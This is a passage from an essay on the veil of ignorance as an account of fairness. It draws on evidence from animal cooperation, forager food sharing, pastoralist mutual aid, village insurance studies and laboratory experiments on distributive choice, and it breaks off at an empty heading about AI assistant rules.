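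Kinship is an unlikely explanation. The researchers calculated that mothers who could recognize their pups would swap them in this way only if the mothers' relatedness were above about 0.7, but the median between females was 0.24. A simpler possibility is that hungry pups beg harder and well-fed mothers have more energy to respond. That could be how the behaviour works from day to day, and the model would then explain why it persists under selection. But in ordinary litters, larger pups get more care. Marshall and colleagues answer that ordinary mothers are too alike for the agreement in their model to arise. This is plausible, but they did not measure the costs of care, which would show whether the mothers of a given litter differ enough.

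The experiment varied inequality, not ignorance. No group of mothers knew which pups were theirs, so the case for the veil's role rests on the model and on the killing of pups when births are not synchronized. The veil is also thinner than Rawls's, because each mother knows whether she is strong or weak. The arrangement reduces inequality among the pups while giving the stronger mother more work.

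*Biased escorts*, an earlier study of the same species, suggests that the veil may last because pups gain by hiding who their parents are. A pup that could prove its kinship to one adult would reveal to the others that it was not theirs.

Researchers can impose the ignorance themselves on captive monkeys. In *Choices behind the veil of ignorance in Formosan macaques*, Lu, Hwang and colleagues (2022) had monkeys choose between divisions of a reward without knowing which share would be theirs. The monkeys chose the equal division more often when another monkey was present. Caution alone cannot explain this, since the gamble is just as risky when a monkey is alone. The most impartial monkeys also tended to be those that most disliked getting less than a partner, so they may have been avoiding envy.

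### Vampire bats and the hungry night

A vampire bat usually returns from foraging with either a large meal of blood or none, much like the two foragers. Females that have fed often regurgitate blood for a bat that has not. Unlike in the gene and mongoose cases, the fed bat knows its current position. But it does not know which of the two bats will be hungry on later nights, so the sharing could be mutual insurance.

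Bats could also share food to help relatives. *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013) reviews the evidence for both explanations. In Wilkinson's original fieldwork in Costa Rica, 95% of the sharing was between close kin, and 70% was mothers feeding their pups. But when the two researchers induced 204 donations over two years in a captive colony, the amount one bat gave another depended on how much it received from that bat, and kinship had no clear effect after they controlled for this. They explain that bats share with those they have bonded with, who are mostly relatives in the wild but may be unrelated in a cage, where any two bats may spend years together. They acknowledge that long captivity might instead disrupt the bats' normal preference for kin.

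Bonds also form between strangers. In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) brought together females from two distant sites in Panama and deprived one bat at a time of food, in 638 trials. Bats groomed each other more and more before the first gift of blood, as though testing a partner before giving up food. First gifts came after 18 days on average when the bats were in pairs or small groups, but after 232 days in a large group that included old companions. In 13 pairs of former strangers, each bat fed the other, compared with about five pairs expected by chance. The researchers found no effect of kinship on which new bonds formed.

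How the bats choose partners is still unclear. Carter, Ripperger and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term cooperative relationships among vampire bats*, found that how two strangers behaved at their first meeting poorly predicted whether they would later bond. Bonds carry over from captivity into the wild. Ripperger and Carter (2021), in *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, attached sensors to bats they had studied in captivity for 21 months and found that past cooperation helped to predict which bats met while foraging.

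Vampire bats seem to benefit from feeding non-relatives. According to *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* (2015), bats that had fed more non-relatives in earlier years had more donors and received more food in a later experiment. This is what we would expect if food sharing works as insurance, since a bat with several donors is safer than one that depends only on its mother.

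Insurance without an enforcer also needs some penalty for those who don't return help, and the evidence for one among vampire bats is weak. The two foragers kept sharing because a single refusal would end the arrangement. Carter's dissertation, *Cooperation and Social Bonds in Common Vampire Bats*, describes an experiment that prevented particular pairs from feeding each other for a time. Their bonds seemed unaffected, and close maternal relatives clearly did not insist on strict reciprocity. Bats may return help over years, and through grooming as well as blood, which would make any penalty hard to detect. But natural selection can favor helping relatives who give nothing back, so Hamilton's rule may be enough to explain sharing between mothers and daughters. Reciprocity remains the better explanation for sharing among unrelated bats, though no experiment has yet shown that they withdraw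 help from a partner that stops giving.

### When information gets through

Some genes carry chemical marks that show which parent they came from, and their effects can differ accordingly. When a mouse litter has several fathers, a gene from one father gains if its pup grows large at the expense of the other pups, while a gene from the mother gains if the whole litter survives. According to Queller, many marked genes affect growth, which the father's copies tend to increase and the mother's to restrain. In a more violent case, fire ant workers with a certain gene kill every queen that lacks it.

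A veil of ignorance can also benefit those who are not behind it. Slave-making ants steal pupae from other nests, and the captives take on the scent of their new colony and work for it as if it were their own. Queller calls this a veil of ignorance too, but one that does not lead to justice.

Natural selection has no foresight, but it favours whatever does best on average across all the positions a gene's carriers occupy, and an earlier self would try to maximize the same average. Selection leads to the prior choice only if information about position is missing, as in fair meiosis, or if using it brings no advantage, as when a bat that refused to share would go hungry later. Otherwise selection can improve behaviour in each position separately, and the lucky keep what they have. Human foragers can see who found the food, so if their sharing resembles a prior choice, something must make the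 lucky worse off when they act on what they know.

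## Fieldwork on food sharing and mutual aid

An Ache man kills nothing on about 40% of the days he hunts. The Ache lived by hunting and gathering in the forests of eastern Paraguay until the 1970s, when they moved to permanent settlements, and they still go on foraging trips. *From Forest to Reservation* (Gurven, Hill and Kaplan, 2002) reports that families on these trips in the early 1980s gave 89% of their meat to other families. A band that pools its meat rarely goes without, even though the men catch about 60% of their game together and so partly share their luck. If their luck were independent, four hunters would all fail on one day in 39, and ten on about one day in 9,500.

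This does not show that the Ache share in order to insure one another. In *To give and to give not*, a review of food sharing in about 45 societies, Gurven (2004) points out that meat would also even out if hungry people took it, if hunters gave it away to show off, or if everyone fed their relatives. Who gives what to whom is more informative. Someone choosing a rule before knowing their luck would want people to share food that depends on luck more widely than food that depends on work, because having to share what they work for weakens people's reason to work. They would also want gifts to go to whoever is in need, even if that person hasn't repaid the last one.

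The two kinds of chooser want different things when some people have lasting advantages. An earlier self who already knows that they hunt well wants insurance against bad days but not against being a bad hunter, while a chooser behind a thicker veil wants both. If only self-interest sustains the arrangement, it should fail once the same people are always lucky, as the persistence condition implies.

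### Food that depends on luck

In *Food Sharing among Ache Hunter-Gatherers of Eastern Paraguay*, Kaplan, Hill and colleagues recorded about 5,500 instances of someone eating during nine foraging trips, and noted who had obtained the food. In three out of four cases, it was someone other than the eater or their spouse, parents, children or siblings. The table shows this proportion for each kind of food.

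| Food | Men | Women | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 89% | 86% | 84% |
| Honey | 79% | 79% | 86% |
| Fruit, palm and larvae | 62% | 54% | 71% |
| Food carried from the mission | 60% | 38% | 50% |

The bottom row is the most useful, because carrying food from a mission involves no luck. People ate this food with their own families far more often than chance would predict. But a hunter's wife and siblings ate no more of his kills than anyone else did, and hunters ate from their own kills less than half as often as chance would predict. A taboo discouraged this, since the Ache believed that a man who ate his own game would lose his ability to hunt.

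Meat also comes in large quantities, so the Ache might share it only because one family cannot finish a peccary. Gurven and his co-authors tested this with a regression that held an item's weight constant. Families still gave away a share of meat about 42 percentage points larger than their share of gathered food other than honey. The share given away fell by about 3 points for each additional item of the same kind that anyone brought in that day. Sharing as insurance would produce this drop, because fewer families are short of food on a good day.

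The settlements are a harder test because by 1998 gardens supplied about 80% of the calories people ate there. Everyone had land, and growing manioc is much more predictable than hunting monkeys. If sharing were only insurance against bad luck in finding food, families should have kept most of their crops, but they gave away 78%. They became choosier about who received food, though. In the forest, nearly every family gave something to every other within two weeks, but at the settlement, no food was given in a third of the possible pairings of giver and recipient during about four months of observation.

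They also paid more attention to what they got back. At the settlement, families gave more crops to those who gave crops to them, with a correlation of 0.34. There was no such correlation for meat in the forest. Gurven suggests this is because anyone who puts in the time can dig up roots, so a neighbour who never has any is probably not working, while a hunter who comes home with nothing may have worked as hard as everyone else. People also make allowances for those who can't work as much, such as pregnant Ache and Hadza women, who do less and are fed by others.

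This fits what someone choosing in advance would want: protection against bad luck that doesn't reward idleness. But the evidence that people punish idleness itself is mostly anecdotal. Among the Gunwinggu of northern Australia, two groups of families agreed to share less with a third that was not producing enough, and resumed normal sharing once it worked harder. When an anthropologist asked the Batek of Malaysia why they did not expel a lazy man, they answered, "because he is a Batek".

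### Need and debt

Maasai herders in East Africa have separate words for giving by need and giving on credit. *Osotua*, which means "umbilical cord", is a partnership in which you ask for animals only if you need them, and give if you can do so without endangering your own herd. The anthropologist Lee Cronk found that the gifts need not balance even roughly over time, and that it is bad manners to mention debt. *Esile* means "debt", and the borrower must return an animal at least as valuable as the one he received. If he dies before repaying, his heirs owe it. A lender who gives up on being repaid may from then on call the borrower "Pasile" ("one whose debt I have forgiven"), which is a mild public reproach.

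*Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) compared the two systems by simulating pairs of herders. Each herder starts with 70 animals and needs at least 64 to support a family. Herds grow by about 3.4% a year, but disasters strike at random, typically killing about 30% of a herd. If both partners have 80 animals and one loses 24, he needs 8 more to get back to 64, and his partner can spare 16. If both have only 70, the victim needs 15 and his partner can spare 6. With equal herds, osotua can therefore make up a 30% loss once each partner has about 76 animals, and above 91 the victim still has enough without help.

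Herds lasted longest when both partners followed osotua, and longer with debt than without any exchange. Debt did worse than osotua because a herder who has not yet repaid one loan cannot get another, even if a second drought strikes, and because the lender caps the amount. Inequality was also lowest with osotua. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same wealth and 1 means that one person owns everything, the figure was 0.58 for herders without partners, 0.52 for those using debt and 0.42 for those using osotua.

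So the Maasai rule looks much like what two herders would choose before either knew whose cattle would die. But the simulated herders follow whatever rule the researchers give them. When the researchers made them less willing to give, neither rule reliably beat having no partner unless herders agreed to at least 80% of the requests they could meet. The model therefore shows why osotua is worth having among people who follow it, but not why they follow it. It helps that need is hard to fake. *Node Survival in Networks under Correlated Attacks* describes herders as asking only for what a partner can verify they need.

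Aktipis and colleagues suggest that giving by need suits misfortunes that nobody can predict, while keeping accounts works well when needs are predictable. If you run short every Tuesday and I run short every Friday, we can keep track of what we owe each other. Recent fieldwork is at least consistent with this. According to *Rethinking vulnerability and humanitarian assistance in the pastoral drylands* (2025), herders in northern Kenya and southern Ethiopia who have lost animals to drought appeal to their clan, which ranks the requests by need. People in Timor-Leste describe the everyday exchange of food between neighbours as two-way. "I give to them, they give to me", says one interviewee in *Household food practices and implications for food security and child feeding* (2026). But when a buffalo dies, its owner has to share the meat.

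Many foragers also share food according to need. In three of the South American groups that Gurven reviewed, a family's share depends on how many people it has to feed, and the G/wi of the Kalahari serve families with dependent children first. The !Kung, also of the Kalahari, consider both need and past gifts. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner described their *hxaro* partnerships, in which people exchange beads, tools and other presents for years, often with partners who live far away. The relationship matters more than the presents because when food runs short in one place, people can stay with a partner in another.

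Distance matters because no sharing rule can help if everyone is hungry at once. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard wrote that "it is scarcity and not sufficiency that makes people generous", since everyone then needs insurance. Gurven's review suggests that the risk of hunger makes people generous but general hunger does not. Accounts of the Ik, the Ojibwa and the Northern Shoshone describe people sharing less in hard times, and the Batak of the Philippines share with fewer households before the harvest, when food is short. A prior chooser might accept sharing less at such times because an even split of too little food can leave everyone worse off, as with the foragers who each need 8 units to survive the night.

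### Why a hunter gives up the meat

Anthropologists have proposed four main explanations for food sharing, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Who controls the food | Who should receive most | Must the recipient give something back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated theft | Those who demand it | The hungriest, and those who are hardest to refuse | No |
| Display | Possibly nobody | No one in particular, as long as many people notice | No, though others may reward the hunter |
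| Kinship | The person who found it | Close relatives | No |
| Direct exchange | The person who found it | Those likely to give in return | Yes |

Tolerated theft is the explanation of food sharing that most challenges the view that an even split is insurance. After a few meals of meat, the rest of a carcass is worth less to the hunter than to a hungry neighbour. The neighbour will fight harder for it, so the hunter does best to let it go. If two foragers are equally strong, and one has 10 units while the other has none, the hungry one values the next unit more until each has 5. Theft can thus produce the same division that someone behind the veil would choose, even if nobody intended to divide the food evenly.

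Several facts in Gurven's review count against theft as a general explanation of food sharing. Hunters often keep more than an equal share. A Hadza hunter's family gets almost twice as much of a large animal as other families do, and the Yuqui of Bolivia keep about 69% of their meat at home. People set aside plates for absent friends while others who are present may get nothing. Chiefs, who should be the hardest to rob, often give away more than they receive. Sharing also shrinks in lean times, when hungry people have the most reason to demand food.

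Kinship affects food sharing in many societies, and in some cases relatives get more even after researchers account for how near they live. But kinship explains little about how the Ache share meat in the forest. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of exchange, since relatives may be more reliable partners. At the Ache settlement, giving was more strongly correlated with receiving between close relatives than between other families, which would be surprising if relatives gave without expecting a return.

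To test for direct exchange, researchers ask whether A gives more to B when B gives more to A. Gurven found estimates for eight societies. For all foods together, the correlations range from 0.14 to 0.65, and most are clearly above zero. For meat alone, the correlation is 0.46 among the Hadza, but the Ache in the forest and the Meriam turtle hunters of the Torres Strait show no relationship. On average, a family that gives another family an extra 1% of its food can expect about a third of 1% of the other family's food in return. That is too much for theft alone to explain but far less than balanced exchange would produce, although these studies last only weeks or months and a favour may take years to be returned. Kaplan and Hill had concluded in 1985 that the sharing of Ache meat and honey fitted both theft and reciprocity, with some qualifications.

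Hunters may also share to advertise their skill. Successful Meriam hunters have more children than others of the same age, and Ache women more often name good hunters as lovers. The pattern is weaker where people insist most on equality. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* (2023) notes that Hadza men with better reputations as hunters had younger wives, but that neither generosity nor foraging success predicted how many children the Batek had. Display also does little to explain why women share roots. Hiwi women in Venezuela sometimes give roots to women who already have plenty, so that nobody ends up with more than before. Gurven interprets such gifts as a signal that the giver is willing to cooperate, which would help maintain an insurance arrangement.

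### What the Hadza do in private

The Hadza of northern Tanzania have an even greater need for insurance than the Ache. Kristen Hawkes and colleagues reported in 1991 that men hunting large game failed on about 97% of days. A camp with six such hunters would get an animal every five or six days. But *Evidence against the “anomalous-is-bad” stereotype in Hadza hunter gatherers* (2022) reports that camps move every six to eight weeks, that anyone can leave for another camp at any time, and that from one year to the next people live with only about a fifth of their former campmates. In seven weeks a man can expect to kill one or two large animals. Two hunters would often part before the meat they gave each other evened out, so sharing has to depend on something that people also find in the next camp.

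Food sharing could be a norm. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* describes experiments in which Hadza contributed honey-filled straws to a common pot. How much they gave depended on the habits of their current camp rather than on their individual generosity.

*The 'I' in Egalitarianism* (Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2019 experiment in which 117 adult hunter-gatherers divided tokens, each worth a banana chip, between themselves and another member of their camp. Participants started with either more or fewer tokens than the other person, and could give some away or take some. The choices were anonymous, according to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*, which accompanied the journal publication in early 2026. Of those who started ahead, 41% gave something away and 30% took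 even more. Of those who started behind, 59% took tokens, often more than they needed to draw level. The most common choice was to take everything.

Smith and colleagues conclude that Hadza sharing may depend less on a private liking for equality than on demands from those who have less, or on norms that others enforce. This counts against the idea that people have internalized the veil so thoroughly that they apply it even when alone, since a resolute or updateless chooser would have split the tokens. It counts less against the idea of self-enforcing insurance, because nobody in the experiment could find out who had been stingy and refuse them meat the next week. The experiment also used only a few banana chips, whereas a zebra provides far more food and can't be hidden from the camp.

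People can consider fairness even when they take from others, and taking, like giving, can depend on need or past conduct. *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* (2025) describes a game in Colombia in which players could take coins from others in their community. Indigenous Emberá on the coast often said they took from people with jobs or money and spared the poor. Inland, many Emberá said they took from people who had not cooperated in the past.

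### How well villages insure their members

Economists can test for insurance in a village without watching who gives what to whom. If villagers pooled everything they earned, a family's consumption would depend on how the village was doing and on the family's usual share, but not on its own harvest. The test fits an equation of roughly this form to several years of data:

change in a family's consumption = a × change in the village average + b × change in the family's own income

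The value of b is 0 under full insurance and 1 if each family lives only on what it earns. Two foragers who always split evenly have a b of 0. In the impatient pair, who could sustain a gift of only 3.6 units, a forager eats 6.4 units on a good day and 3.6 on a bad one. Consumption rises by 2.8 when income rises by 10, so b is 0.28.

A pair who always split their food 9 to 1 would also score 0, because the test measures whether people's fortunes change together, not whether they are equal. Even a perfect result would therefore match only the choice of an earlier self who knew their usual place in the village.

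In 1994 the economist Robert Townsend applied the test to three poor farming villages in southern India. The data ruled out full insurance, but the villages came surprisingly close. Families' consumption rose and fell with the village average and responded only a little to their own income, illness or unemployment. In one village, the landless were less well protected than their neighbours. Martin Ravallion and Shubham Chaudhuri later argued that Townsend's method made insurance look better than it was. A low b has other possible causes, since a family can get through a bad year without help from neighbours by eating stored grain or selling a bullock.

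Christopher Udry avoided this problem in his 1994 study of villages in northern Nigeria by looking at the loans themselves. Borrowers who had done well repaid about 20% more than they had borrowed, while those who had done badly repaid slightly less. Repayments also depended on the lender's luck, with lenders who had suffered a setback getting back about 12% more than they had lent and lucky ones about 5% less. These loans are debts, but the amount owed depends on need, so they fall somewhere between esile and osotua. They still left families exposed to some risk that full pooling would have removed.

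Marcel Fafchamps and Susan Lund found in 2003 that families in trouble in the rural Philippines received gifts and interest-free loans, mainly from friends and relatives. The village as a whole did not insure them, and they received more help for some misfortunes than for others.

If sharing networks provide insurance, it matters who has one. Wright, Piperata and colleagues (2026), in *Food sharing networks in a multi-ethnic, predominantly indigenous peri-urban community*, interviewed 106 households on the edge of Manaus in Brazil. Households with larger networks of two-way sharing felt more secure about food, even after the researchers accounted for income. That may be because sharing protects people, or because households with enough food can afford to share. The researchers recruited participants through community leaders and meetings, so they may have missed the most isolated households.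 *The characteristics and experience of community food program users in arctic Canada* found that 28% of the programme users it studied in Iqaluit had nobody who could share hunted or gathered food with them. Someone behind the veil of ignorance, who might turn out to be one of them, would not want help to depend on having friends.

### When the same people stay ahead

The best hunters among the Ache, Hiwi and Yuqui regularly give away more food than they get back. At the Ache settlement, people who produce more also give away a larger proportion of what they produce, as under a progressive income tax. *The Food Sharing Debate*, a case study from Siberia, notes that much food flows one way, from skilled or lucky hunters to everyone else. These patterns contradict the prediction that sharing covers bad days but not a lasting lack of skill.

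Good hunters who share food may get insurance in return. Ache who gave away a larger share of what they produced were more likely to receive food when they were ill or injured. Even a consistently successful hunter can fall ill, so people's positions change more over a lifetime than over a season. Positions also change with age. In several groups, young hunters give game to older men with more children to feed, and may expect to be in that position themselves one day. Such lifelong insurance would be close to a choice made before people knew their positions, but nobody has measured whether the best hunters receive enough in return to benefit from it.

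Binmore mentions nineteenth-century reports of nomadic peoples in North America who abandoned the old and infirm when times were hard. We would expect this under self-enforcing insurance, since people who will never hunt again have nothing to offer in return. Anyone who knew they might grow old would presumably have wanted a different rule, unless the alternative was for everyone to starve.

Differences between people last longer under farming and depend more on effort. Gurven cites cases among the Hadza, Batek, Hiwi and Agta in which attempts at farming failed because others kept pressing the hardest workers to give away their crops. A sharing rule that suits hunting can therefore work badly for farming, and a chooser who knew about both might have foreseen this.

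A regular salary fixes positions even more firmly. Hwang, MacLaren and colleagues (2026), in *Reciprocal exchanges across multilayered networks show an emerging patron–client system*, mapped gifts and favours among 79 households in rural Bangladesh in 2017 and 2018. Households still shared, but salaried ones gave cash and received household goods or labour in return. The researchers found no such pattern for landowners or local political leaders, the traditional patrons. They interpret this as a new patron–client system, in which both sides gain but one comes to depend on the other. They surveyed the village only once, so they infer that the system is new by comparing it with older accounts.

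People whose positions never change can still have reasons to exchange things if each has something the other lacks. In the Congo Basin, BaYaka foragers traditionally brought meat and honey to their farming neighbours, the Bandongo, and received manioc, fish and metal tools. According to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026), each BaYaka clan had ties to a particular Bandongo family. But this kind of trade depends on having something to offer, so it does not help someone who has neither cash nor labour to give.

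Wealthier people do not always withdraw from mutual insurance. Hwang and colleagues cite research in Tanzania and Indonesia in which richer people took less part in reciprocal support, but among the Tsimané of Bolivia, wealthier people had more sharing partners and gave them more.

### Living foragers and the distant past

If fairness grew out of sharing food, as Binmore argues, it did so before written records, and living foragers are the closest available comparison. But Binmore warns against assuming that they live as prehistoric foragers did. In his account, population growth in prehistory led most people to take up farming, while the remaining foragers lived on the edges of deserts and the polar ice, with nowhere else to go. To survive there, they developed customs of ridicule and ostracism that he thinks earlier foragers could escape by walking away.

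The Hadza complicate this argument, because they can move to another camp whenever they like and still share widely. Freedom to leave may even help keep people equal. Stibbard-Hawkes et al. (2025) analysed 666 observations from four African forager groups and list moving camp among six mechanisms that maintain equality. However, a Hadza who leaves joins another camp where people also expect meat. Binmore's early foragers could have gone where nobody expected anything from them, though they would also have had nobody to insure them.

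The Ache figures are also weakened by how the foraging groups formed. *Why Do Foragers Share and Sharers Forage?* (Gurven, Hill and Jakugi, 2004) points out that every foraging trip on which anthropologists measured sharing started from a settlement. People chose to go, often with particular companions. Records of 753 trips between 1995 and 1999 show that men tended to forage with those they already shared food with at home. The generosity of the forest camps may therefore partly reflect friends travelling together, and a band that could not choose its members might have shared less evenly. However, Kaplan and his co-authors found the foraging itself almost identical to what the Ache reported of life before contact.

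Evidence from other primates does not depend on how living foragers behave. UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Anthropologists Study the Genesis of Reciprocity in Food Sharing* reports that Adrian Jaeggi and Michael Gurven compared food sharing across species and found that monkeys and apes return favours much as people do. If the similarity comes from a common ancestor, returning favours is much older than hunting bands or norms of fairness. Giving to a partner in need who has not repaid the last gift, as the Maasai do, could be far more recent.

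## Experiments that put people behind a veil

Experimenters can put people behind a veil of ignorance by asking them to decide how to divide some money before they draw lots for the shares. Unlike a Hadza hunter who has brought home a zebra, the participants don't yet know who will be lucky. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer started running such experiments in the 1980s to find out whether people would choose as Rawls or as Harsanyi expected.

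### A floor under the average

The experimenters ran 98 sessions at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw, each with a group of five students. The groups considered four principles for distributing income. One maximizes the lowest income, which is the maximin rule applied to money, and another maximizes the average income. The other two also aim for a high average, but one guarantees everyone a minimum and the other limits the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. In most sessions the group discussed the principles and picked one. The experimenters then chose an income distribution that fit the principle and paid each student a random income from it, scaled down to at most about $40.

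In some sessions the students earned their money by correcting spelling mistakes in dense sociological prose, and the principle determined how much the best spellers had to give up. The students could not calculate their odds because they did not know beforehand what the task would be. These sessions come closer to Rawls's veil than most later experiments, which tell people their exact chances.

Of the 81 groups that made a choice, about three-quarters chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average without a guarantee, and only one chose to maximize the lowest income. Groups that had to agree unanimously always did so when their discussion time was unlimited. Seven Polish groups failed to agree, but the experimenters had mistakenly cut off their discussions after five minutes. In the standard version of the experiment, nine of the 12 Polish groups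 and all 14 North American ones chose the guaranteed minimum, although Poland was then under communist rule. According to Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020), the highest average with a guaranteed minimum is also the most popular choice in later experiments with real money.

Before the discussions, most students already ranked a floor above the alternatives, which suggests that groups did not settle on it only as a compromise between people who wanted different things. Even in the groups that went on to choose the highest average, a floor and the highest average started with nearly equal support.

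Someone with the foragers' square-root utility would not choose quite this way, because they would always see some value in moving food from a richer to a poorer person, however well off both are. The floor principle ignores inequality above the minimum. The students were more like people who insure their houses. The philosopher R. M. Hare made this comparison in 1973, arguing that people buy fire insurance to rule out a calamity, a much more modest aim than making the worst outcome as good as possible.

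### Caution or concern for others

Students who guarantee a minimum behind the veil may care about the poor, or may just fear being poor themselves. It is hard to tell which because, as *Biases in choices about fairness* points out, if 2% of a society lives in poverty, each chooser also has a 2% chance of being poor.

Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, separated the two motives in an experiment with 167 students in Mannheim. Each student divided 12 units of money between a better and a worse position. Each unit moved to the worse position lost half its value, so moving nothing left 12 and 0, and moving 8 units left 4 and 4. Some students knew that they held the better position. Others chose behind a veil, with an even chance of getting either position, and another student got the other one. All of them also faced the same gamble alone, with nobody receiving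 the other payment. Any difference between their choices in the gamble and behind the veil should therefore come from concern for the other person.

| Average number of units moved | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew they held the better position | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Gambled alone | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Chose behind the veil | 2.8 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

Most of the veil's effect also appeared in the gamble, so caution explains most of the effect, and practically all of it for men. Women, however, moved 1.3 units more when another person was involved. Only 18 of the 131 students behind the veil chose full equality.

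The lost value also lets us compare the students with Harsanyi's observer. An observer whose utility equals the money received would move nothing. The best choice is to move 4 units with square-root utility, 6 with logarithmic utility, and 8 under the maximin rule. The average student was thus slightly less cautious than the two foragers. But the students earned only about €16 each, and people may be far more cautious about a lifetime's income.

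In *Risk versus social preferences under the veil of ignorance*, Frignani and Ponti (2012) also compared choices made from known positions, behind a veil and in private lotteries. They concluded that risk aversion alone could explain the choices behind the veil. In the published version of the Mannheim study, Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) maintains that many people also value equality for its own sake. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since choices in the Mannheim gamble and behind the veil differed by only 0.4 units on average.

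Support for maximin varies much more between experiments. Hörisch cites two paid studies in which about 20% of people chose in line with it, a 1979 study with 52%, and an unpaid one with 65% to 83%. In the 1979 study, people divided a fixed $3, so an equal split did not reduce the average, and anyone who disliked risk had reason to choose it. In the unpaid study, generous choices cost participants no money.

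### Predicting choices behind the veil

If choices behind the veil combine gambling with concern for others, a person's attitudes to each should predict those choices. Kariv and Zame (2009), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, prove that they do, under certain assumptions. Their method replaces each division of money with a "selfish equivalent", the amount that a person would find just as good to receive if the other person got nothing.

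Suppose Ann likes getting 8 units while Bob gets 2 as much as getting 9 while he gets nothing. She likes getting 2 while he gets 8 as much as getting 4 while he gets nothing. Behind the veil, an 8-to-2 split is then worth as much to her as a coin toss between 9 and 4 for herself, with nothing for Bob. Suppose also that she likes an even split of 4 units each as much as 5.5 for herself alone. She should then choose the unequal split whenever she prefers that coin toss to a sure 5.5. With square-root utility she does, because the toss has an expected utility of 2.5 and the sure 5.5 has a utility of about 2.35.

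In theory, someone who gives nothing away when positions are known should make the same choices behind the veil as when gambling. Someone who treats another person's money like their own should choose the same division with or without a veil. Kariv and Zame tested this with students at UCLA and Yale Law School, who made many choices of each kind. Many selfish students behaved as predicted, but a substantial number did not.

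One possible reason is that these students violate the proof's independence assumption, which is related to the axiom Diamond criticized. A person who thinks a fair draw makes an unequal result acceptable may judge a division differently when chance decides who gets what. The data could not settle this, because the formal test was too weak to distinguish gambling from choosing behind the veil. Still, the failures are evidence against the idea that the two choices are the same for everybody.

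### Looking at the worst outcome

In 2016 Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues looked for a link between the two choices without using a veil. Participants divided money among three other people and separately chose gambles for themselves. Those who favoured the worst-off person when dividing tended to avoid gambles with a very bad outcome, while those who favoured the largest total tended to accept riskier gambles with higher average payoffs. Both groups paid most attention to the lowest payoff in both tasks.

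Concern with the lowest payoff was also associated with activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region that researchers link to taking another perspective. *Economics of the community mechanism* quotes the team's suggestion that both tasks involve a shift from "myself/now" to "other/future". Kappes, Kahane and Crockett (2016) draw the same comparison in *From risk to fairness*, describing a gamble as a conflict between a lucky and an unlucky self.

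This is the most direct evidence that people think about the two choices in similar ways, as we would expect if fairness had developed from insurance, as Binmore argues. But it does not show whether fairness or insurance came first. A habit of checking the smallest number could also produce some of the similarity. Kappes and colleagues add that activity in the same brain region does not mean that the same neurons are involved in both choices.

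Participants also followed maximin more often for others than for themselves. Kappes and colleagues suggest that choosing for others feels morally weightier, or that people are less sure what others can bear. Participants' own earnings may also have mattered, since avoiding a gamble reduced what they could expect to earn, while protecting the worst-off stranger did not. Helping the worst-off in these tasks reduced the total only moderately, and Kappes and colleagues doubt that people would still follow maximin if a tiny gain for one person meant large losses for everyone else.

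Later studies support parts of the finding. Kodani, Saito and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive justice and risky decisions*, added choices behind a veil and again found that people who favoured the worst-off also gambled cautiously. In *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?*, participants rejected the division with the largest total 73% of the time, and their mouse movements were influenced more by the lowest payoff than by overall inequality. In a 2026 brain-imaging study, *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, people allocating harm spared one person from especially severe harm in 59% of choices, even though this increased the total.

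By contrast, Brennan, Güth and Levati (2008) found no relation between people's attitudes to risk and their concern for others. Both results can be right, because someone may care little about strangers and still look first at who gets least when asked to divide money among them.

### Saving the most lives or years

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments, with 6,261 people, on whether imagining a veil changes people's later moral judgments. One used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one person in front of a runaway trolley would save five others. Some participants first said what they would want for themselves if they had an equal chance of being any of the six. Pushing would raise their chance of survival from one in six to five in six. These participants then judged the ordinary dilemma, and approved of pushing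 more often than people who had not done the exercise.

To test whether the exercise works merely by making people think about numbers, the researchers used a dilemma about a self-driving car that can save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. Some participants imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian, and others a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. Both groups had to reason about probabilities and other people's positions, but the first group, whose odds matched the number of people in each position, was more willing to sacrifice the passenger.

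Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, applied the method to a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrives just before a 25-year-old, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. In the first study, with 414 people, 66% of those who had done the veil-of-ignorance exercise thought it acceptable to save the younger patient, compared with 53% of the others. In the second study, which analysed 1,256 people, the figures were 61% and 53%.

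The exercise's effect differed greatly by age in the second study. Among people aged 60 or over, approval was 33% without the exercise and 62% with it. Among those under 31, it was 66% without the exercise and 62% with it. Only 37 of the older people had done the exercise and passed the comprehension checks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers included everyone who had failed the checks, approval among older people was still higher with the exercise, at 55% compared with 33%.

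Participants' choices behind the imagined veil still varied with their own age. When asked what they would want if they had an even chance of being either patient, 83% of the youngest group chose to save the younger one, compared with 62% of the oldest group. Across all ages, 77% wanted the doctor to save the younger patient, but only 61% then judged it acceptable, so at least 16% of participants rejected their own earlier choice as a moral rule.

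These results do not favour Harsanyi over Rawls. If we compare whole lives, maximin also favours saving the younger patient, because then nobody dies before 65, whereas saving the older patient means somebody dies at 25. In the footbridge case somebody dies either way, so maximin favours neither choice.

### Rules for an AI assistant

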